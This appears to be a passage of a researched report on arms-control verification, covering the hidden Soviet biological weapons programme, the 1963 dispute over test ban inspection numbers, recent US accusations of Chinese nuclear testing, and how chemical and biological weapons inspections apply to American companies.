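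In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. The following spring the American and British governments asked the Soviet government to end it. They did so privately because Mikhail Gorbachev was already in serious political trouble and they did not want to weaken him further.

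Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher or their senior officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, about biological weapons. Gorbachev first said he didn't know but would find out. Later he said the Soviet Union had no such weapons, and that he had heard the Americans did. Bush sometimes sounded unsure of his evidence, if the Soviet accounts of these conversations are reliable.

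Gorbachev knew that the programme existed, and Leitenberg thinks the Politburo papers leave no doubt about it. It is less clear how accurately he understood it, because military officials habitually lied to him and the rest of the Politburo, and the KGB, the secret police, controlled much of the information that reached him. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defence industry, sent him a three-page memorandum that described the programme but contained some false information, including the claim that the United States was doing the same thing.

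The foreign ministry knew that the Soviet reply to the American and British complaint was false. When Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, delivered a draft, the deputy foreign minister Viktor Karpov said he knew none of it was true.

Gorbachev agreed to destroy tens of thousands of tanks and a whole class of nuclear missiles, but he did not end the biological weapons programme, which was much less useful. Slides published by CISSM attribute this mainly to timing. By late 1990 he had lost the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe, several republics wanted independence, food was running short, and he depended on the support of the army and the KGB, which he would have had to overrule to end the programme. He may also have found the lie convenient, since admitting the programme existed would have meant admitting that his government had broken the treaty throughout his years in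 office.

By 1990 the American and British governments had established beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviet Union was violating the ban, but they responded with a series of private requests. They had good reasons for holding back, but a Soviet official who predicted in 1971 that discovery would have few consequences would have been right.

### The trilateral agreement

Boris Yeltsin, the leader of newly independent Russia, admitted under American pressure in 1992 that the programme had existed and continued until that March. In April he decreed its end. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it and had advised him to continue it, but he never did.

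More defectors came forward, including Alibek, and the American and British governments concluded that weapons work was still going on. In September 1992 they got Russia to sign a joint statement in Moscow that promised access to the defence ministry's biological sites. Foreign teams had first visited Soviet facilities in 1991, and they made further visits until 1994. What they saw confirmed their governments' suspicions, but the three main defence ministry laboratories stayed closed.

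The process failed over reciprocity. The trilateral agreement allowed Russia to demand visits in return, which Britain had opposed in the earlier talks with Gorbachev. Russian negotiators insisted that all sides agree on definitions and detailed rules before anyone entered a military site, because they said the lack of such rules had led to false accusations. They also asked to see American military medical laboratories overseas. When Russian diplomats made a concession, the military and the Military-Industrial Commission reversed it. President Clinton and his officials appealed to Yeltsin repeatedly, without result, and the talks ended in 1996.

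Russia had plausible reasons for its demands. Few great powers would let a rival inspect their military laboratories without getting something in return, and it is natural to suspect a foreign military laboratory that studies infectious diseases. Russia may also have worried about its secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. But Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators deliberately made the talks fail, and the evidence favours his reading, because the officials who made the demands had run the illegal programme and had already lied about it for years. This is a general problem for managed access, because a state hiding a violation can ask for the same safeguards as a state with honest worries about secrecy.

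Western aid was more successful than the inspection agreement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave American and European staff access to the sites and let them see that the work had become legitimate. Nobody offered the defence ministry laboratories a deal they wanted. States also tried to add an inspection protocol to the convention itself, but failed in 2001. Russia has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

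### Whether Moscow thought the Americans were cheating

From the mid-1960s, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the operation until 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether the agent sent a final message correcting the story or just stopped reporting.

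The timing fits the popular explanation well. For up to a year and a half before the Central Committee decided, Soviet intelligence was receiving reports that the Americans had not really disarmed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas took the possible effect seriously in their 2012 history. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes them as calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" and says it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. According to the Bangor Daily News, the book also says, more specifically, that the deception may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

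Two years later, however, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, foreign ministry officials and senior managers of the programme, and according to his slides none of them had ever heard of the operation. It also does not appear in any surviving account of the scientists' memorandum or the Central Committee's decision.

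The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A false report could have led officials to increase one kind of production even if it wasn't what persuaded them to break the treaty. The book also says only that the deception "may" have had these effects.

The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 never mention the American operation, but that does not settle the matter. They date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision, and deal mostly with how to hide the programme or wind parts of it down. The people writing them had little reason to explain why an earlier leadership had expanded it, and committee papers would be an odd place to name a secret source. The interviews have a similar weakness, because a manager could have believed what intelligence officers told him without knowing where they got it. With the official archives closed, no one can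 rule out that the double agent's reports reached someone influential in 1971.

There are better reasons to doubt that suspicion drove the decision. The scientists wanted money for their field and would have wanted it whatever the Americans were doing. The programme was already more than forty years old. In two decades, Soviet intelligence never identified a place where the supposed American work was going on. Senior Soviet officials were dismissive when the United States invited them to see its former sites, which would be odd if they were worried about what went on there.

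The weapons were also poorly suited to countering an American threat. Soviet aircraft could not have delivered them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and there is no evidence that the Soviets completed a germ warhead for their long-range missiles. The likely targets were in Europe or China. A government trying to deter an American germ attack would presumably have worked harder on reaching America. Even Leitenberg finds the purpose puzzling, and he suggests that the weapons builders may have been out of control.

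Soviet officials said that the Americans were cheating. Scientists in the defence ministry's institutes heard that "US is doing it" and that their job was to defend the motherland. KGB officers gave Biopreparat staff the same message in occasional briefings, never with any evidence. Zaikov repeated it to Gorbachev, and Gorbachev repeated it to the Americans. Some of these people may have believed the claim, but it was useful whether or not it was true, because it gave scientists a patriotic reason for illegal work and gave a leader an answer to the other side's complaints. The Soviet government also had a long habit of inventing such charges. It had accused the United States of using germ weapons in the Korean War, and Soviet officials acknowledged in internal papers from 1953 that the accusation was a fraud.

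Soviet suspicion of the United States was probably more important as a justification for cheating than as a cause. In 1971 the United States had just given up its biological weapons program, so the Soviet Union could gain an advantage that nobody would match, and the treaty gave the Americans no way to find out. This is the prisoner's dilemma with a very low chance of discovery. Trusting the Americans to comply would arguably have made cheating more attractive, because the expected advantage would have been greater.

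The American deception was still reckless. It gave Soviet officials who wanted the programme an argument against colleagues who didn't. The United States could also hardly ask the Soviets to trust its unilateral disarmament while it was paying an agent to tell them the disarmament was fake.

### Whether seeing the other side's view calms people

Suspicion may matter more in other cases than it did in this one. In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma", one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which arms in response and so seems to confirm the first state's fears. An obvious remedy is to get each side to consider the other's point of view. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports matching survey experiments from 2016 that tested this remedy on members of the public in China and the United States.

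*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes how Chinese and American respondents judged scenarios in which their countries confronted each other in the South China Sea and in Hawaii. Respondents in both countries thought that their own side was acting defensively and that the other side's motives were offensive. The gap was wider among the Chinese, who viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

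The researchers then asked some respondents to first consider how the other side saw the situation. This made Americans more willing to respond to a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate, because they took such a step as a sign of weakness.

The Chinese result is less strange given that people work out what a rival is thinking from what they already believe about it. If they believe the rival is aggressive, imagining its thoughts gives them more reasons for alarm. Abbe reviews other experiments with similar results. In one, students in the Chinese province of Zhejiang played a game in which they could send money to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. A simulated arms race with Canadian players had a more encouraging result. Pairs did better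 jointly, and ended more peacefully, when both players took the other's perspective.

Telling people about the security dilemma does not seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel surveys in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four ideas that scholars expect to reduce fear: states can sometimes tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and each side's fears feed the other's. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat.

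These results do not rule out reassuring a suspicious country. A sentence in a survey about telling weapons apart is much weaker evidence than an inspector's report that the rival has none. The experiments also concerned military confrontations rather than agreements, and some evidence suggests that treaties are different. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a study in the *Journal of Politics*, asking Americans to consider a proposed treaty from a foreign leader's perspective changed few minds overall but noticeably raised support among independents and moderate Republicans.

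Opinions have also changed since 2016. The share of Americans who regard China as an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and Abbe guesses that American respondents might now react more as the Chinese ones did. But American attitudes have since softened a little, with 27 percent viewing China favourably in 2026, up from 14 percent in 2023.

A more basic objection is that ordinary citizens don't negotiate treaties. Kertzer addressed this in other work by comparing 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the general public. He found that scholars exaggerate the differences between the two. Committees don't reliably correct their members' errors either. In an experiment he ran with three colleagues, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's determination than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information.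 The experiment was about determination rather than bad faith, but a group that forms its view of a rival early and revises it slowly will be hard to reassure about either.

Abbe recommends that officials rely less on imagination and look for information that could disprove their assumptions about a rival. Western governments in the 1970s, which wrongly assumed that the Soviets were complying, would have benefited from this advice as much as suspicious governments do.

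## The nuclear test ban and the dispute over how many inspections were enough

In talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that there should be some inspections, but they couldn't agree on how many. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

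### From twenty inspections to seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried to stop testing without a treaty. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, describes how Moscow announced in March 1958 that it would halt its tests if the United States and Britain did the same. The moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

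Meanwhile, the diplomats haggled over inspections. The figures below come from a TIME chronology, a letter from President Kennedy to Khrushchev, and *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive.

| When | Inspections a year the Americans wanted | Inspections a year the Soviets offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
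| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years, or just over 4 a year | 2 or 3, with a hint that even this might go |

By April the gap was down to one or two visits a year, although the sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how the treaty should be worded. In *Proving the Negative*, an article that applies the lessons of arms control to AI, Daley (2026) points out that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about the right number, according to the State Department's official history (Office of the Historian, *Summary of Print Volume VII*).

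### What an inspection could settle

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, producing mostly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart when an event is large and many stations record it. A small event may reach only a few stations, as a faint signal mixed with background vibration. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones. In 1963 the American government held that the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In March of that year, the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported that advances in seismology were making the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

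An example with invented numbers shows why the difference between three and seven inspections could matter. Suppose seismometers record 20 unexplained events a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they visit it. Three visits would have a 15 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeded one in three, so seven visits would be just enough to deter it and three would be too few.

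But a state developing a new warhead might need several tests. If three of the 20 events are tests, three visits would find at least one of them 40 percent of the time, and seven visits 75 percent of the time, so either number would be enough. Better instruments would also help. If they cut the unexplained events from 20 to eight, three visits would find a single test 38 percent of the time. How many inspections are enough depends partly on what seismologists can measure and partly on guesses about how many tests a cheater would need and how much it would gain from them.

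The Soviets had their own reasons to want a low number. In November 1961 they withdrew their offer of inspections, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The worry had some basis, since they had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory in 1960. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes the two outlooks as sincere and opposed. Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty unless someone could check it, while the Soviets thought that checking on military activity without disarmament was much the same as espionage. To Moscow, a test ban offered a great deal of checking and very little disarmament, because it would have destroyed no weapons.

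Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that he was not sure he understood the difficulty, and that he would not let inspections become mixed up with other national aims. He may well have meant it, but no president could promise that inspectors would forget what they saw. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, seven visits may have been more than the Soviets could tolerate, while three were fewer than the Americans thought they needed.

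In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. Western governments had long favoured such a ban as an alternative to a complete one, according to ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy. Once the ban no longer required inspectors, the negotiators in Moscow produced a signed treaty in only three weeks.

### The argument over muffled tests

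During the first test ban talks, from 1958 to 1960, the physicist Edward Teller, a prominent opponent of a ban, asked his colleague Albert Latter to work out how well a country could hide a test in a large underground cavity. An explosion in a big enough space pushes less sharply on the surrounding rock and so sends out a weaker seismic signal, an effect called decoupling. Latter's tentative findings suggested that such a test would be much harder to detect, and they strengthened President Eisenhower's preference for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

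The method was physically sound, and the United States and the Soviet Union both later tested it. Kitov (2026) reports in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that one Soviet explosion in a cavity was not detected seismically outside the country.

It was much less certain that a government could rely on this method to cheat. The government would have to dig an enormous hole in suitable rock without anyone noticing, and keep the explosion's radioactive products inside. Kitov notes that material can seep to the surface through cracks and expose a test that no seismometer picked up. A cheater also couldn't be sure beforehand how much the cavity would muffle the blast. A 2012 report by the American National Academies of Sciences called this uncertainty "a difficult technical challenge", according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026).

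Scientists and officials on both sides could use the same uncertainty to support their case. Daley describes opponents of a complete ban as making the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, then insisting that any remaining chance of evasion ruled the treaty out. Supporters stressed how hard evasion would be and what a government would suffer if caught. Opponents had the easier task because they needed only one way a test might escape notice, while supporters had to show that every way was impractical.

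The pattern lasted for decades. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, examines later negotiations on limiting tests and accuses opponents of a ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw. It argues that whether limits could be adequately verified was not the main obstacle to extending them, and blames several American administrations for avoiding the real question behind the technical one.

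### Who decides how much doubt is adequate

Gallagher (1999) traces the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton in her book *The politics of verification*. She finds that the usual American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreements. On this view, a government can't determine whether a monitoring system is good enough from its detection limit and false alarm rate alone. Politicians have to decide that, and to do so they need a coalition of officials, soldiers and legislators who may want different things from a treaty. Some people in Washington disliked a test ban for reasons unrelated to Soviet cheating. An advisory panel told the Kennedy administration that an agreement could hinder the development of nuclear weapons, but that the government should weigh this against the risk of war.

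Some of the doubts, however, were about real defects. Cavities do muffle explosions. The Soviet government did run a huge illegal weapons programme under a treaty that nobody could check, and Western officials who found that risk tolerable in 1972 were wrong. People who dismiss every technical objection as political will miss the ones that are correct.

Daley accepts both points. He expects some challenges to any future agreement to expose genuine flaws, and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". One way to tell them apart is to ask critics what evidence would satisfy them. No evidence would satisfy someone who objects to any possibility of evasion, however remote. The American government of the day apparently could be satisfied, as it cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven in two and a half years.

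It also helps if scientists from rival countries settle what the instruments can do before their governments take up positions. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva sketched a monitoring system with seismometers and checks for radioactivity, as Corden recounts, but it met for less than two months, and the political talks opened that autumn. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, later spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, so a tested design was ready when governments finally wanted a complete ban. Negotiators built these methods into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but he warns that it took twenty years and depended on existing arms control institutions. The technical work also did not prevent a political fight over whether to ratify the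 treaty.

### A network without inspectors

The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the United States reads this as a "zero-yield" rule. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that states may not carry out any test that produces a supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that sustains itself and grows. They may still blow up weapon components with ordinary explosives if no such reaction follows. But the treaty does not define an explosion. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, said in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. Liang says the negotiators all understood the zero-yield rule. If governments do disagree about what the rule is, even perfect instruments would not settle the dispute.

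The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna had 307 of its planned 337 monitoring facilities working in February 2026. They detect vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, as well as airborne radioactive particles and gases. According to a CTBTO statement of 6 February 2026, the network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared and can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere, roughly 3 percent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. That threshold is a tenth of the five kilotons that worried US officials in 1963. Near known test sites, where seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of old explosions, they may be able to detect explosions of a few tons.

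The treaty also provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious events, which the two sides could not agree on in 1963. No country can demand one yet because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The Russian government blames the delay on the United States, saying the Americans do not want to be bound by international limits, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), though Russia's own withdrawal weakens this complaint.

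### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Since 2019 the State Department has reported that Russia carried out nuclear experiments that broke the zero-yield rule, but its evidence had gaps. According to a passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), the United States did not know how many such experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. The Biden administration kept the finding about Russia's earlier conduct. The department had expressed only "concerns" about China's conduct.

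On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and his officials' explanations did not settle it (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). He then accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both denied.

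On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide its testing, and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. His speech, which appears in the *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, came the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. China called the accusation completely groundless.

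The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, then gave a time and a magnitude of 2.75. On 17 February, the CTBTO added that its network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a test, so the CTBTO could not say with confidence what caused them.

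NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a signal with strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce, but noted that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the satellite images inconclusive too. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts the two events more than 100 kilometres from the test site, although NORSAR could not fix the location of its signal precisely. Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method and found 30 possible small events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. No analyst had reviewed them, but they show how many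 faint signals an accuser or a defender could choose from.

The American government may have much better secret evidence. The public evidence does not establish that China conducted a nuclear test, but it doesn't rule one out, because a successful muffled test would leave little trace. American analysts were in a similar position over Iraq in 2002.

### Suspicion as a reason to test

DiNanno presented the alleged tests as the reason for Trump's order. Yeaw went further on 17 February and said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). He argued that a country that keeps to zero yield while its opponents don't is at an "intolerable disadvantage", The Washington Times (2026) reported.

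China said that Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Some evidence supports this claim, since officials in Trump's first term debated testing in 2020 to gain leverage in arms talks with Russia and China, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026). But two administrations had made similar charges against Russia before anyone needed an excuse, so Washington's suspicion is probably sincere. In a trust dilemma, sincere suspicion is enough to end mutual restraint, even if it is mistaken.

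The United States had not resumed explosive testing by early December 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps towards a test that year. He believed the White House was still exploring its options, and warned that an American test would probably lead other countries to test. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect muffled tests. It repeated the charge against China in its announcement (NNSA 2026).

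Ratifying the treaty would not soon give Washington inspections to check whether others are cheating, because eight other countries would have to ratify it too. The nuclear powers could agree on a smaller measure by themselves. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the same agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their permitted underground experiments, to confirm that no forbidden chain reaction took place. The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

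## Inspecting American chemical and biotechnology companies

The inspections Kennedy wanted would have taken foreign inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Inspectors looking for chemical or biological weapons also have to visit factories that make plastics, medicines or vaccines, because some of the equipment there can make weapons. Private companies own most of these factories in the United States, so a president who agrees to inspections is agreeing on their behalf.

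Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* describes a "golden rule" of multilateral arms control, that a treaty's rights and obligations apply equally to all its members. If the United States wants inspectors to visit plants in Russia and Iran, it has to let them into similar plants at home. It led the push for tough chemical weapons inspections, then wrote exceptions for itself. In 2001 it rejected an inspection agreement for biological weapons altogether.

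### How inspectors get into a private plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks whether members comply. The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of their ingredients. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, from which a chemist can make mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

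Companies that handle more than a set amount of these chemicals report it to their government, which declares it to the OPCW. Inspectors make routine visits to some declared plants to check whether the work there matches the declaration. Software picks the Schedule 3 plants at random, with weights that spread visits fairly among countries and reflect what the OPCW knows about each site.

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The United States proposed such inspections in 1984, when Vice President George Bush took a draft treaty to Geneva that allowed them at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 review of the treaty's first two years, reports that the proposal shocked other governments, which were used to checking compliance with arms control agreements from a distance.

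Managed access makes such inspections bearable for the host. Inspectors and their hosts negotiate access to the sensitive parts of a site (Tucker 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). Managers might turn off computers, lock up documents, cover equipment with cloth and specify where inspectors may take samples. In return, the managers must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

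American law also lets the owner of a plant refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and officials then need a warrant from a judge. To get one for a challenge inspection, they have to show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and a foreign government's suspicion might not be enough. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to, which presumably reassures owners who fear a fine for something unrelated to weapons.

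### Why chemical companies accepted inspections

In 1978 the American negotiators invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, to advise them, and it did so for several years. Companies therefore helped shape the rules on managed access and confidentiality that they would later have to follow. Tucker thinks this built trust on both sides and that the association's "unqualified support" was crucial when the treaty reached the Senate.

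It also helped that chemical plants have relatively few secrets to hide. Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce, explained this at a September 2000 hearing, which the House Committee on Government Reform published as *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). He said chemical companies had already published much of what there was to know about their production. Their remaining secret was often a single catalyst or technique, which they could withhold from inspectors fairly easily.

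Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the hearing about seven of the first companies inspected. They had screened their documents and covered equipment, and all seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. None thought the visit had brought bad publicity. The companies that reported their costs gave figures from about $6,000 to $107,000, though they calculated them in different ways. By then, military sites had hosted 270 inspections and monitoring visits, and the Defense Department knew of no leak of sensitive information.

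These results are reassuring, but seven companies is a small sample, and a company that had lost a secret might not find out until a competitor used it.

### The exceptions Congress wrote

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force. The senators set a condition that no sample could leave the country for analysis. Congress repeated this condition in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which President Clinton signed that October, and added two more exceptions.

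| Subject | The treaty, or what governments had agreed | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspections | Members must accept them at any site | The president may refuse one that "may pose a threat" to national security interests |
| Samples | Inspectors may send them to certified laboratories abroad | No sample may leave the United States |
| Mixtures containing Schedule 3 chemicals | An informal understanding that companies would declare them from a concentration of 30 percent | Companies declare them only from 80 percent |

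The first exception removes most of the value of challenge inspections. A president can refuse an inspection just by deciding that it "may" threaten national security, and every government can think of a reason to believe that. Some Clinton officials called the clause standard wording that would protect the country from frivolous requests, while others said no president would ever use it. Smithson replied that the treaty already had ways to deter and punish such requests. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, pointed out that if nobody intended to use the clause, it would only invite other countries to write their own.

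Senator Joseph Biden called the ban on exporting samples a "huge loophole". Inspectors carry their own instruments and would rarely need to send samples abroad, but the database in those instruments was incomplete, and several governments had insisted on limiting what the instruments could reveal. A full laboratory can work out the structure of an unknown chemical, and that structure may be the strongest evidence that a country has cheated.

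American officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory so it could test samples without taking them out of the country. Smithson thought this would fail because the treaty's members would have to approve the laboratory and probably wouldn't. They would also doubt an American test of an American sample, just as Americans would doubt a suspected cheater's test of its own chemicals.

Smithson says chemical companies did not ask for these exceptions. In an earlier article, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, she wrote that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules, and she blamed the exceptions on members of Congress who feared for American secrets. If she is right, the organisations with the most to lose were content with managed access, and the exceptions came from politicians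 who distrusted foreign inspectors more than those organisations did.

There is still a case for the presidential veto. A challenge inspection could in principle take foreign inspectors into a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that a government may sensibly refuse if even managed access would reveal too much. But the veto covers "any facility in the United States", and it could have been limited to the few sites where managed access might not be enough.

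### Whether other countries followed

Two governments told José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who ran the OPCW, that they would adopt the same ban on exporting samples. Smithson does not name them, and their stated intent is weaker evidence than a law would be. She has better evidence that other countries copied the way American officials treated inspectors.

The United States had the only working programme for destroying chemical weapons, so other governments could watch how it dealt with inspectors before their own turn came. American officials tried to limit how many shells inspectors could tag for sampling, and Russia and South Korea later repeated their arguments almost word for word. India resisted the use of weighing equipment after the Americans had refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent. Smithson relied on anonymous interviews for much of this account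 and acknowledges that India may have learned of the American position another way.

The dispute over weighing shows how hard it can be to tell why a country has refused an inspector's request. American officials said they refused because they were worried about accidents. Privately they admitted that some containers were not completely full and that some of the contents had evaporated, so weighing them would have exposed errors in the American declaration. They apparently had nothing worse to hide, but an inspector who met the same refusal in another country could not have known whether officials were hiding record-keeping errors or cheating.

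Reciprocity was most obvious in a dispute over declarations. By mid-June 1999, inspectors had made more than 500 visits in 29 countries, including 120 to commercial plants. The United States had still not declared its chemical companies, and Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their territory until it did. The Commerce Department had hosted ten industry inspections by September 2000.

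However, Germany, France and Japan sought to protect themselves without needing an American example, by pushing for a rule that let the host photocopy inspectors' notebooks. Smithson argues that inspectors are less likely to write down a suspicion if the people they suspect will read it, and that a government can bar any individual inspector without giving a reason.

Nobody knows how much damage the presidential veto has done, because no president has had a chance to use it. No government demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Such a demand is politically difficult because it is a formal accusation, and a government that expects a refusal has even less reason to make one.

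### What made biology harder

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and its members tried to add some after the Soviet violation was discovered. More than 50 countries began talks in Geneva in January 1995 on a protocol, or supplementary agreement. The draft borrowed its structure from the chemical treaty. Governments would declare the sites most suited to weapons work, inspectors would visit some of them routinely, and members could request an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak. Tucker notes that the negotiators mainly wanted to make cheating more complicated, and did not expect to detect violations as reliably as inspectors could under the nuclear and chemical treaties.

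An inspector at a chemical plant can look for a shortfall by comparing what goes in with what comes out. This doesn't work at a vaccine plant, because microbes multiply. A chemical arsenal takes tons of material, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax can make an effective weapon, and Tucker estimates that a 50-litre fermentor could produce enough for a deadly arsenal in weeks. Modern plants can also remove all traces in a few hours by flushing their tanks and pipes with hot water and disinfectant.

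Even finding a dangerous microbe may prove little. A company that makes a vaccine against botulinum toxin must first produce the toxin in quantity, and makes it harmless only late in the process. Inspectors who arrived before then would have to judge what the company meant to do with it. They would also have many sites to consider, since even breweries and bakeries have equipment that can grow microbes.

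Biotechnology companies also have more to lose than chemical companies. A chemical company can cover a catalyst with a cloth, but a drug company's most valuable secret may be the genes of a living organism. A visitor who took a sample could grow as much of the organism as he liked. One estimate valued the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin at more than $1 billion. Majak told the House committee that taking samples at biological plants was therefore "out of the question", although it would have been one of the few ways to find out what a plant was making.

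### The American refusal of 2001

For the first three years of the talks, American officials could not agree on what they wanted. The National Security Council favoured stronger inspections, while the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted weaker ones that would protect military and business secrets. They reached a compromise in January 1998, when a confrontation with Iraq over its weapons made the lack of a policy awkward. The compromise ruled out the random visits to declared sites that most European governments wanted, and required a majority vote of the members' governing council before any challenge inspection.

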